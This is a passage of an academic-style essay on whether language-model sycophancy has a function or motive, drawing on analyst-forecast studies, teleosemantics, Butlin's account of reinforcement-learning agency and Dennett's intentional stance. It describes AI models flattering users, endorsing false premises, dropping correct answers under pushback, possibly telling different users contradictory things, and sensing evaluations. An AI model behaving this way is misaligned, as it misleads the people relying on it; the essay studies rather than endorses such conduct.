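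Published forecasts can be too optimistic on average even when every analyst is honest, if the most pessimistic analysts do not publish. Suppose that ten analysts estimate a company's profit at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 million, and that the true figure is 5.5 million. If the three analysts with the lowest estimates do not publish, the average published forecast is 7 million. If the estimates were twice as far apart, leaving out the same three would double the error. Consistent with this, real forecasts are more optimistic on average when analysts disagree more about a company.

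McNichols and O'Brien studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who covered 3,774 companies. *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) reports that analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favourable and stop when it was unfavourable. Companies that analysts had just added earned a higher return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' capital, than companies they already covered. Companies they dropped earned less, and companies that none of them covered earned less still. Analysts were also slower with bad news. The median time between downgrades of a stock was 127 days, compared with 98 days between upgrades.

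Here selection acts on opinions rather than people, and analysts may still have a motive. McNichols suggested several reasons why analysts keep quiet about stocks they view unfavourably. Any investor might buy a promising stock, but advice to sell interests only those who already own it. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with managers, who supply information and may hire the firm's bankers. An analyst's forecast can therefore be sincere even if the decision to publish it is strategic.

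### Careers that reward optimism

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked the careers of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no figures on pay, so they ranked the houses by prestige and treated a move to a more prestigious house as a reward. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52 per cent more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62 per cent more likely to move down. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, optimistic analysts, who often forecast above the consensus, were 90 per cent more likely than others to move up and 38 per cent less likely to move down.

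The reward for optimism was larger where employers had more to gain from it. When analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had underwritten (helped sell to investors), accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock-market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the ten years before.

Hong and Kubik also recount a replacement that the financial press often cited. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, judged technology stocks with traditional valuation models and would not accept company managers' figures. After he left, the bank hired Henry Blodget, who accepted the managers' optimistic projections. The bank's published opinions could so become more favourable without either man changing his mind.

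The career figures show that the profession favours optimists, but not whether they are sincere or raise their forecasts to advance their careers. An earlier paper by Hong, Kubik and Amit Solomon found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after making bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus. The young analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew the risk. Culling alone should have made the older survivors the more timid group.

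Sincerity can also be separated from calculation by comparing what analysts tell different audiences. Small investors follow recommendations to buy or sell, while large investors discount these and follow earnings forecasts. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both, but an analyst who wants to attract small investors without losing the respect of large ones has reason to inflate only the recommendations. Analysts whose employers have underwritten a company's shares fit the second description, making more favourable recommendations than other analysts but lower earnings forecasts. Among the other analysts, the two kinds of optimism tend to go together. This comparison is a test of equivalence under change, since only the audience differs while the analyst and the company stay the same. It suggests that some analysts were selected for sincere optimism while others have a motive to flatter.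 These results are hard to reconcile, though, with Hong and Kubik's finding that careers reward high earnings forecasts, especially where the employer is an underwriter.

### Yes-men as a response to pay

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained agreement entirely by incentives. In his model, a firm wants a worker to investigate a question and report honestly, but it cannot check the report against the truth. Instead, it pays the worker more the closer the report is to the manager's own imperfect impression. The worker has some idea of what the manager thinks and shades the report towards it. Nobody in the model enjoys flattery, and the manager would be better off hearing what the worker found.

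Suppose that an adviser's scouts put the enemy at 12,000 men, and he has heard that the ruler believes there are 8,000. The scouts and the ruler are equally reliable, but the rumour about the ruler's opinion adds an error with twice the variance of the scouts' error. If he has no other information and the errors are independent, his best estimate of the enemy is 11,000, because the ruler's opinion is also evidence. His best guess at the ruler's opinion is 10,000, and reporting that number brings him the greatest reward, so he shades his report by 1,000 men. If he knew exactly what the ruler thought, he would report 8,000 and have no reason to send out scouts.

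The ruler could stop the adviser from shading his reports by paying him a fixed wage, but then the adviser would gain nothing by investigating carefully. The firm in Prendergast's model therefore has to give up some honesty to get more effort. Like the careerist at court, the model's yes-man would change his report at once if he heard a new rumour about the ruler's opinion or if the pay rule changed.

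### Elster's demand for a feedback loop

Optimistic analysts bring in business for brokerage houses, but by Jon Elster's criteria this alone does not explain why there are so many of them. Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, argued most fully in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) that a practice's benefit to a group explains the practice only under strict conditions. The practice must produce the benefit, the people who carry it out must not intend the benefit, and the group must not recognise where the benefit comes from. The benefit must also keep the practice going through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group. Elster complained that social scientists often show that a practice is useful and then assume the loop exists.

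None of the cases above meets all of these conditions. Hong and Kubik come closest, since they measured a link between optimism and later success. They infer that optimists rise because they bring in trading and banking business, but they did not trace the money from individual forecasts to promotions. If employers do promote optimists for that reason, they recognise the benefit, and the explanation depends on their intentions even where the analysts are sincere. McNichols and O'Brien explain how analysts' silence biases the published record, but they did not show that the benefits of this bias keep analysts silent. Prendergast's worker slants his report on purpose, so explaining his behaviour does not require a feedback loop.

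In Schneider's model, similar people recruit more people like themselves, and the bank study found signs of this loop in both departures and recruitment. But the loop would operate whether or not similarity helped the organisation. The carmakers provide evidence that change can cause a firm to fail, but not that the survivors lasted because customers valued their reliability.

A selection explanation can succeed without meeting Elster's conditions. The ruler's dismissals explain why his court agrees with him, even if he knows what he is doing and even if the agreement ruins him. Elster's conditions apply to the stronger claim that the agreement exists because it benefits somebody.

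## Functions without intentions: what agreement is for

Biologists often explain an organ by its benefit. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, although no animal planned to have one. Such explanations are puzzling because an organ's benefit comes after the organ and so can't have caused it. Many philosophers of biology solve the puzzle by appealing to past selection. Their solution supports the view that a language model's agreement can have a purpose even if nothing in the model intends to please anyone.

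### What a heart is for

Hearts pump blood and also make a noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. The philosopher Larry Wright suggested in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This definition turned out to be too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The poisoning explains why the leak is still there, but it would be odd to call it the leak's function.

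Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) tied function more closely to selection. On their account, the selected-effect function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection kept it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited the better hearts. The noise their hearts made had no such effect. The leak has no function because selection never favoured it over an alternative.

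Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons to accept this account. It separates functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's ability to hold up glasses. It also shows how an effect can help explain the trait that produces it. If the stripes of earlier zebras deterred biting flies, and striped zebras left more descendants as a result, that partly explains why zebras have stripes today. Finally, it allows for malfunction. A broken arm keeps its function even when it can't perform it, because the function depends on the arm's history rather than its present state.

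A trait can have a function without being common. Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 per cent of males look like females. The unusual features of these males still have functions. Sycophancy could have a function even if it appeared in only a small share of a model's answers.

### Functions that come from learning

Philosophers have also used functions to explain how a brain state can be about something in the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, this approach, called teleosemantics, holds that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. The usual example is a frog that shoots its tongue at passing flies. Selection kept this response because it caught flies, so the brain state that triggers it represents a fly. If the frog snaps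 at a speck of dirt, the state misrepresents the dirt as a fly.

Natural selection is too slow to explain what an animal learns in its lifetime, but Fred Dretske extended the approach to learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates Dretske's account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird pecks, likes the taste, and becomes more likely to peck when it is next in that state. For Dretske, behaviour counts as action if an internal state correlates with some feature of the surroundings and the system learns to produce the behaviour in that state partly because of the correlation. Without the learning requirement, a thermostat's behaviour would also count. In the bird's case, the state represents red pellets, and the bird eats because of what it "thinks" is in front of it.

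A chatbot could meet the same conditions. Suppose some internal state reliably occurs when a user has stated an opinion, and training links this state to agreement because agreeing with stated opinions has earned high scores. On Dretske's account, the state would represent that the user holds an opinion. The model need not represent the user's pleasure, because the state correlates with the opinion.

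Millikan's definition of function requires copying, as when parents pass a trait to their offspring. She includes learning by trial and error because she regards each repetition of a behaviour as a copy of earlier ones. Garson finds it more natural to say that one disposition outlasts another, and argues that this is enough for it to have a function. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. Some connections between brain cells can also outlast others because of what they do, although they don't reproduce. In Garson's version, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to be reproduced or retained more than its rivals in a population.

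Critics offered rocks on a beach as a counterexample. Soft rocks wear away faster than hard ones, so hardness explains which rocks remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks are not a population in this sense if each would erode at the same rate without the others.

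Under this definition, whether the advisers' agreement has a function depends on whether the ruler has a quota, which seems strange. If he dismisses every adviser who doubts his plan, however many there are, the advisers are like the rocks and their agreement has no function. If he keeps only the twelve most agreeable of twenty, each adviser's chances depend on the others, and agreement acquires the function of satisfying him. Some defenders of Millikan argue that nobody has yet found a workable definition of a population for Garson's theory.

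### Does training count as selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training a language model is the kind of selection that teleosemantics requires. Training tends to keep weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's answers, when they reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in a direction calculated to reduce error, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because both processes set a standard of success. This seems right for selected-effect functions, which depend on why a trait stayed rather than how it first arose.

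The rivals are harder to identify. A model has only one set of weights at a time, so whole sets of weights seldom compete. But different ways of answering compete during RLHF. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so if the chance of agreement rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of everything else must fall from 50 to 40. Ways of answering therefore affect one another's chances, as Garson's definition requires.

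Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, draw the same parallel using a simple learner that picks responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. If the weights stand for numbers of individuals, the process also describes a population in which successful types multiply.

A trained network therefore satisfies Garson's version of the theory if what training retains is tendencies to answer. It satisfies Millikan's if a repeated kind of answer counts as a copy of earlier ones, and Dretske's if the model contains an internal state like the one described above. However, Garson offers his theory only for biology, and a model is an artefact. The philosopher Nicholas Shea partly supports extending it. He counts learning from feedback as a source of function alongside natural selection, because both produce complex systems that reliably bring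 about certain outcomes.

Artefacts can also acquire functions that their makers did not originally intend. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker added colours and moulds for children. They deny that lubrication is the function of WD-40, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker designed it to displace water and has not changed the basic product to lubricate better. They compare language models to Play-Doh because developers use RLHF to adjust a model that already predicts text, for example so that it satisfies users or adopts an agreeable tone.

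### A purpose that nobody has in mind

If training kept agreement because it pleased raters, then the function of agreement is to please people. This goes further than an as-if explanation because it makes a claim about the model's past, which is false if training kept the agreement for some other reason.

Selection can give a trait a purpose without a motive. A model's habit of agreeing, for example, may have a long history of pleasing raters even if the model has no expectations about them. A motive can also exist before selection has acted, as when a careerist flatters the ruler on his first day at court in order to please him.

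The function also determines what counts as failure. If a user finds the model's praise cloying and closes the chat, the praise has failed at its function, just as a zebra's stripes fail when a fly lands. Developers may instead judge failure by what they wanted from the model. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a fault by OpenAI's standard, but the model may have been working properly given what training had rewarded.

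### Kept for itself or carried along

Agreement might also have become common without being what raters liked. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this kind of case with a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom. The result is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because colour makes no difference to which balls get through. A trait gets its function only from what there is selection for.

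Raters could favour agreeing answers only because those answers tend to be warm. Suppose that raters approve of 70 per cent of warm answers and 30 per cent of cool ones, whether or not they agree with the user. Suppose also that 80 per cent of agreeing answers are warm, but only 30 per cent of disagreeing ones are. Raters will then approve of 62 per cent of agreeing answers and 42 per cent of disagreeing ones. Training on these judgments could make agreement more common, but only warmth would have the function of pleasing.

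Raters could prefer answers that agree with the user because those answers also tend to be warm, confident or accurate, since users are often right. A raw difference such as the 10.6-point gap in Anthropic's crowdworker data could arise this way even if no rater liked agreement itself. Researchers can separate the effects of agreement and warmth by showing raters warm disagreement and cool agreement. The answer matters to developers because training on warm corrections should reduce agreement if it only came along with warmth, but if raters like agreement itself, they will go on rewarding it in any tone.

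### Agreeing, pleasing or scoring well

Even if agreement itself won approval, its exact function would remain unclear. An agreeable answer confirmed the user's opinion, pleased the rater and raised the reward model's score, and all these effects helped preserve the habit. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces it to Jerry Fodor in 1990 and lists more than a dozen attempts to solve it.

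Frogs and toads are again the standard examples. According to Neander, a toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the state responds to. Shea focuses on what explains the response's success. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, on Shea's account, the frog fails if it catches a small black thing that isn't a fly or isn't nutritious, because the habit was worth keeping for the food it provided. On Neander's account, the frog has still perceived the object correctly.

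Agreement could similarly be for scoring well or for pleasing people. The reward model's score directly changes the language model, often without any person reading the answer, which is a reason to say that agreement is for scoring well. But the reward model scores agreement highly because it learned from people who liked agreement, so Shea's reasoning favours pleasing people. The two readings differ on whether agreement has served its function when an answer is so effusive that people dislike it but the reward model scores it highly.

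Coelho Mollo and Millière, two philosophers who apply teleosemantics to language models, also suggest that a model's internal states might track features that matter for reward but match no human concept. Karl Bergman argues that philosophers should accept some indeterminacy as real. Accepting it makes little difference here, because agreement has a purpose without an intention on every reading. But it does reveal a difference between a model and the careerist. If the ruler's secretary kept a score that decided promotions, the careerist could choose between pleasing the ruler and raising his score when he couldn't do both. A function alone doesn't determine which a model would do.

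### Selection for truth or for belief

Indeterminacy also affects whether approval training can select for accuracy. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that RLHF can connect a model's internal states to the world because raters can reward answers for being true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that internal states can become beliefs if fine-tuning selects them for contributing to truthfulness.

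Williams makes a similar distinction between pretraining and RLHF. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it, and a model still names Warsaw as the capital. If the model's task is to predict text, it succeeds, because people still write that. If its task is to answer correctly, it fails. If its task is to please raters, it succeeds until they hear the news.

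Other philosophers doubt that raters can give a model a function directed at the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that the model's connection to the world derives from that of human raters. These objections are strongest where raters can't check an answer, because selection can then favour what they already believe over what is true. They may also take agreement with a mistaken user for accuracy.

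Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that RLHF should determine whether a model has meaningful internal states, since RLHF is a relatively marginal step and most of a model's abilities come from pretraining. This is a serious objection to using RLHF to explain meaning in general, but a weaker one to the claim that agreement acquired a function, because a small adjustment can be enough to strengthen one habit at the expense of another.

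### A model produced by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact physical copy of a man. Historical theories imply that Swampman's heart has no function and that his thoughts are about nothing, at least at first, although he walks and talks like the original. Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan, Dretske and Neander among the philosophers whose theories face this objection.

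A language model's weights are a long list of numbers in a file, so a random number generator could happen to produce exactly the weights of a sycophantic chatbot. If both models ran on the same software, the chance model would agree with the same users as often as the original and have the same effects on them, and further training would change both in the same way. But no rater ever approved of the chance model's agreement, so its agreement isn't for anything. An ordinary copy of the chatbot's file is different, because the original's training explains why the copy agrees.

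Butlin accepts the corresponding verdict that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. As Garson suggests, this is less strange if a function is a historical property, like being someone's sibling. Two people could be physically identical even if only one of them is your brother. The drawback is that knowing a trait's function doesn't help someone who already knows the model's weights predict what it will do. The trained model and the chance model would behave the same way in training, respond the same way to changes and have the same effects, but only the trained model's agreement has the function of pleasing.

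### Having a function without having a goal

A heart has a function but pursues no goals. Butlin argues that whether a machine has goals depends on how it learned. His first example is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which an algorithm compares each answer with the correct one and adjusts the network accordingly. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for action, since it learned to answer "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet is plainly not an agent, so Dretske's conditions must be too weak.

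Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN never sees the correct move. It sees the screen and any change in the score, and its moves affect what appears next. A move that earns nothing may still be necessary for reaching a position from which high scores are possible. DQN therefore estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

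*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Repeated adjustments pass credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

A chatbot could learn to flatter in this way. Suppose each conversation has two turns and γ is 0.9. If the chatbot opens with a correction, the user gives it 1 point immediately and 3 points for its next answer. If it opens with a compliment, the user gives it no points immediately but is in a better mood and gives the next answer 5 points. The estimated values will approach 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 for the correction and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the compliment, so the chatbot will learn to open with the compliment even though the correction earns more at first.

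Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, because the system produces an output for what it contributes to success over a whole episode. On his view, an agent is a system that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to this contribution. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over the episode. Only systems that have learned this way have goals in Butlin's sense. AlexNet has features with functions, but its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and its training would ignore such an effect if there were one.

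Several borderline cases show what the definition requires. A system that averages the total reward that followed each of its past actions qualifies, even if it never predicts the next situation. A system that learns only which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify, because its choices leave the situation unchanged. A supervised learner that copies a skilled player's every move doesn't qualify either, because its learning never responded to the consequences of those moves. A reinforcement learner still qualifies after its training ends, because the training still explains what it does.

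Butlin argues that defining agency by the reasoning just before an action would miss an important difference between AlexNet and DQN, because neither reasons much in the moment.

Goals in Butlin's sense are not necessarily motives. He sets aside what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, and the distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. A chatbot with a fixed habit of opening with compliments would have a goal if it had acquired the habit because compliments raised later ratings. It would have a motive only if an internal state led it to choose the compliment because of the approval the compliment was expected to bring. DQN comes close to this, since it picks the action with the highest estimated reward.

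### One answer or a whole conversation

According to Butlin, a language model that has only been pretrained has no goals. Its predictions during pretraining don't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to exploit the effects of its outputs. When people later use it to produce text, each word it writes becomes part of its input, but it didn't learn under those conditions. Butlin notes that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, but he doesn't say whether InstructGPT is an agent.

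His criteria give different results for approval training depending on what counts as an output. In single-turn training, each score covers one answer to one prompt, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. If the whole answer is one output, the model is in much the same position as the system choosing among slot machines, so its agreement can acquire a function but the model acquires no goal. If each word is an output, the answer is an episode, because every word changes the text the model continues. The model could then learn to begin with "Great question" because that opening tends to lead to sentences that score well.

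Any goal acquired in this way would extend only to the end of the answer. Single-turn training does not reward putting a user in a better mood for the next question, because each episode ends after one answer. Multi-turn training can reward this if a real or simulated user replies to each answer and earlier answers receive credit for later approval. If each answer is credited only with its own score, the earlier turns just make the prompt longer, and training still does not reward long-term flattery.

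Butlin also describes a hypothetical chatbot that predicts how a user will respond to each possible answer, evaluates the resulting conversations and chooses its answer accordingly. If it valued approval, it would be much like the careerist at court. It could stop agreeing as soon as it predicted that a particular user would prefer an argument, even if agreement had always won approval before.

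## The view that flattery requires a motive

If agreement can have a function without any intention behind it, "sycophancy" may be the wrong name for it. Germani and Spitale argue that a language model can't be a sycophant, however often it agrees with people or praises them. They say a sycophant fawns on someone important to gain an advantage, whereas a model has no interests, concept of advantage or social goals. They instead call the behaviour complacency, meaning a tendency to leave a user's claims unquestioned because training and design have favoured agreement.

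### From figs to flattery

Germani and Spitale defend their definition by pointing out that, throughout the word's history, a sycophant has been someone who acts for a purpose. The Greek *sykophantēs* combines words for "fig" and "show". On the most widely accepted account, it meant an informer who accused others, often falsely, under Athenian laws on the export of figs. Later Greeks used it for opportunistic accusers in general. In Latin and French its meaning moved closer to "hypocrite" or "deceiver", and it came to mean someone who flatters the powerful only in modern English.

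Germani and Spitale argue that "complacent" suits a system that agrees without aiming at anything, because the word never implied a strategy. It comes from the Latin for "to please greatly". The French *complaisance* meant going along with something without resistance, and in English the word became a criticism of people too satisfied to notice problems. Germani and Spitale add that researchers can measure complacency, for example by counting how often a model accepts a false premise or corrects one without being asked.

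Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Alignment Without Understanding*, but use the word "sycophancy" for both humans and AI. They describe human sycophancy as deliberate manoeuvring for personal or professional ends, and AI sycophancy as a result of training data, objectives and design choices. They also say that a human flatterer may steer the conversation towards a subject that invites praise, or endorse a view before hearing all of it, whereas a chatbot mostly waits for the user to state an opinion and then agrees, and may reverse its position when the user objects.

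This passivity suggests habit more than motive, since an ambitious courtier would not wait for the ruler to mention his victories before praising them. But a model that learned from single answers has had little practice steering conversations, so its passivity is weak evidence that it has no motive.

Batzner and colleagues also begin with the figs and conclude that sycophancy is an inherently human-centred idea, but they consider the listener as well as the speaker. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' answers as sycophantic. Until researchers measure this, Batzner and colleagues recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment". Measuring perceptions would show how an answer comes across, but not why the model gave it, because people can mistake a sincere compliment for flattery or skilful flattery for sincere praise.

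### What the history of a word can show

The word "sycophant" has already lost features that once seemed essential, since in ancient Athens it meant someone who accused others. It may still imply a purpose only because, until recently, all flatterers were people. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, but that was no reason to deny that machines could calculate.

The history of the word "sycophant" does support the claim that a model that acts for no purpose is not a sycophant, provided the word keeps its ordinary meaning. But nobody can learn from the word whether a model acts for a purpose, just as a biologist can't learn from the history of the word "heart" whether a newly discovered animal has one.

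"Complacent" also has problems. Complacent people are pleased with themselves or their situation and miss dangers they ought to notice. That is an attitude, so a system without attitudes can't literally be complacent either. The word also suggests inaction, which suits a model that lets a false premise pass but not one that calls a poor business plan brilliant. It fits even less well when a model abandons a correct answer after a user asks "Are you sure?", because a complacent expert would stick to the answer.

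Germani and Spitale could reply that they use "complacency" as a technical term for any failure to challenge the user. Researchers who define "sycophancy" without reference to motives can defend their term the same way.

### Do models lack purposes?

Germani and Spitale offer less support for their claim that models have no purposes. They write that models "merely generate outputs shaped by optimization and statistical patterning", and cite the philosopher Sybille Krämer, who holds that chatbots operate on the statistics of words and not on meanings. But a model could be shaped by optimisation and also have a purpose. Optimisation explains how the model came to give agreeable answers, whereas a purpose would be part of how it produces them. Similarly, a person's ambition may be explained by his upbringing and still motivate what he does.

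The point about statistics also proves too much, because it would rule out understanding in people. Goldstein and Levinstein note that human thought involves much pattern recognition, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises attempts to debunk the idea that language models have minds. It argues that the everyday practice of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to them carries some weight, although further evidence could overturn those attributions. It recommends more caution about consciousness.

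Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words can have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, chatbots can't flatter at all, because a chatbot that produces the words "What a brilliant plan" has not praised anything. The words "You're right" wouldn't express agreement either, so even complacency would have to be defined by how readers take the model's words.

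Researchers have good reasons to be careful about attributing goals to models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on scheming by AI systems often uses the language of beliefs and goals without enough evidence. In one example, researchers found that models did better than chance at judging whether a transcript came from an evaluation, and wrote that models "often know" when someone is evaluating them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can make reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but that researchers still dispute what drives language models have, if any. This uncertainty counts against saying that a model wants approval, but it counts equally against the claim that it doesn't, which Germani and Spitale need for their argument.

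### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of attributing goals to a system without looking inside it. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. An engineer could predict when an alarm clock will ring from the physics of its parts, but it is much easier to assume that the clock will work as designed. A chess computer's design is too complicated to follow, so an opponent predicts its moves by assuming that it has goals and will choose rationally. Dennett calls this third approach the intentional stance. An observer who assumes that an adviser wants promotion and that he believes the ruler rewards agreement can predict that the adviser will praise the next plan, without knowing which words he will choose.

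*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. Used this way, it gives an as-if explanation, which Germani and Spitale could accept. But Dennett himself held a stronger view, called interpretationism, on which any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity really is a believer, because there is nothing more to having beliefs. He insisted that the patterns the strategy relies on are objective. In his example, Martians might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, but would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order.

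*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism to models that use newly invented names to refer to things. It argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the details of the software do, and that interpretationists therefore have evidence that models have such states. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or even intelligence, so on this view a model could want something without feeling anything.

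Interpretationists still have to say what a model wants. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious difficulty is that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour, so the model doesn't seem to be pursuing one goal. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. If a model supports a tax cut when talking to one user and opposes it when talking to another, it may be lying to at least one of them.

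Goldstein and Levinstein do not settle the question. If the second answer is right, the model is a flatterer in the full sense. But anyone can call a response an attempt to please after seeing it, so the hypothesis deserves credit only if it predicts beforehand which response each user will get.

The philosopher Keith Frankish, who builds on Dennett's work, reaches a different conclusion in *What are large language models doing?* (2024). He describes asking ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac's wedding, including where the bride was that day and which town an admirer should visit. He argues that nobody could have predicted the answers without crediting the model with a belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv (on another trial it named Paris). By this standard, models have many beliefs.

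The intentional stance assigns a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a model does not need food, company or allies. Frankish therefore credits it with a single basic desire, to play a "chat game" of producing cooperative replies, much as one might credit a chess computer only with the desire to play chess. He calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires. Even someone who readily attributes mental states to models may therefore agree with Germani and Spitale that models do not flatter.

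Sycophancy is awkward for this account because the rules of the chat game require replies to be truthful as well as relevant. A model that answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then repeats a user's mistake, has made a bad move it could have avoided. Frankish accepts that models often break the rule about truth, but random lapses would not favour the user's opinion. To predict these mistakes, an interpreter must also attribute to the model either a desire to please or a simple tendency to repeat what the user says.

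### Would a thermostat be a flatterer?

A theory that attributes goals wherever they help with prediction may attribute them almost everywhere. Suppose a thermostat displays "Excellent choice!" whenever someone changes the temperature. A guest could predict the message by assuming the thermostat wants to please people and believes that compliments do so. If the theory therefore counts the thermostat as a flatterer, most people would conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

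Dennett partly answers this objection. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is lets us predict nothing we didn't already know. He allows an ordinary thermostat a few very thin beliefs, which aren't about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. It would have beliefs about heat if it had enough ways of learning about the temperature and acting on it, such as seeing people shiver, working out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer.

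Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns the idea into a rule he calls the unity condition. An observer may attribute a goal only if it unites behaviours that no single mechanism covers. A sea creature that moves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not meet the condition, because one mechanism explains the movement. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, can meet it, because its actions may have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food. The complimentary thermostat does not meet it, because a link between the dial and the message accounts for everything the thermostat does.

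The same test applies to chatbots. If a model simply endorses whatever the user has just asserted, we need not suppose that it wants to please anyone. We would have reason to suppose this if the model agreed with one user, argued with another who enjoys arguing and hid bad news from a third, and the only thing these answers had in common was that each was likely to win approval.

Bennett uses a similar method to identify what an animal wants. A monkey might give an alarm call to make its companions believe that a leopard is near, or only to make them climb a tree. To tell which, an observer needs cases in which the call would produce the belief but not the climbing. Similarly, to tell whether a model seeks to please people or to score well, an observer needs cases in which an answer would achieve only one of these.

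Bennett's test excludes the thermostat, but passing it would not prove that a model has a motive like the careerist's, because the test covers only behaviour and a motive is an internal state. On the theories of desire that Frankish calls deep, researchers would still have to look for that state inside the model.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a middle position, describing models as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires". Roughly, these are the desires an interpretationist would attribute to a model, without the claim that they are real. On this view, a model that passed Bennett's test would be at least a quasi-flatterer.

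### The name, the cause and the blame

The word "sycophancy" mixes up the questions of what to call the behaviour, what causes it and who is at fault. Researchers can simply agree on a name, but they have to study models to find the cause.

A listener may be misled equally whether or not the flatterer has a motive. A patient who replaces her medicine with a herb because a chatbot gave her fluent reasons to do so is in the same danger whether the chatbot was complacent or sycophantic. Germani and Spitale themselves stress that such answers make a mistaken belief seem justified as well as repeating it.

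Telling the patient that the chatbot has no motives might not protect her either. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer, even when they recognised the flattery as insincere or inaccurate. More practically, Germani and Spitale also recommend asking "Is X true or false? Explain why" instead of "Explain why X is true". They add that teaching people to write better prompts will not be enough while companies keep rewarding engagement.

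Germani and Spitale's table on blame lists three cases. In the first, well-meaning developers reward agreement by accident and so produce a complacent model. In the second, developers who want to keep users comfortable deliberately exploit a model's complacency, so the developers are the sycophants. In the third, developers reward corrections and penalise uncritical agreement, which makes the model less complacent. The table omits a company that flatters regulators while selling a blunt chatbot, although Germani and Spitale say elsewhere that developers can be sycophantic towards regulators. This case would strengthen their point that developers' attitudes and models' behaviour can vary independently.

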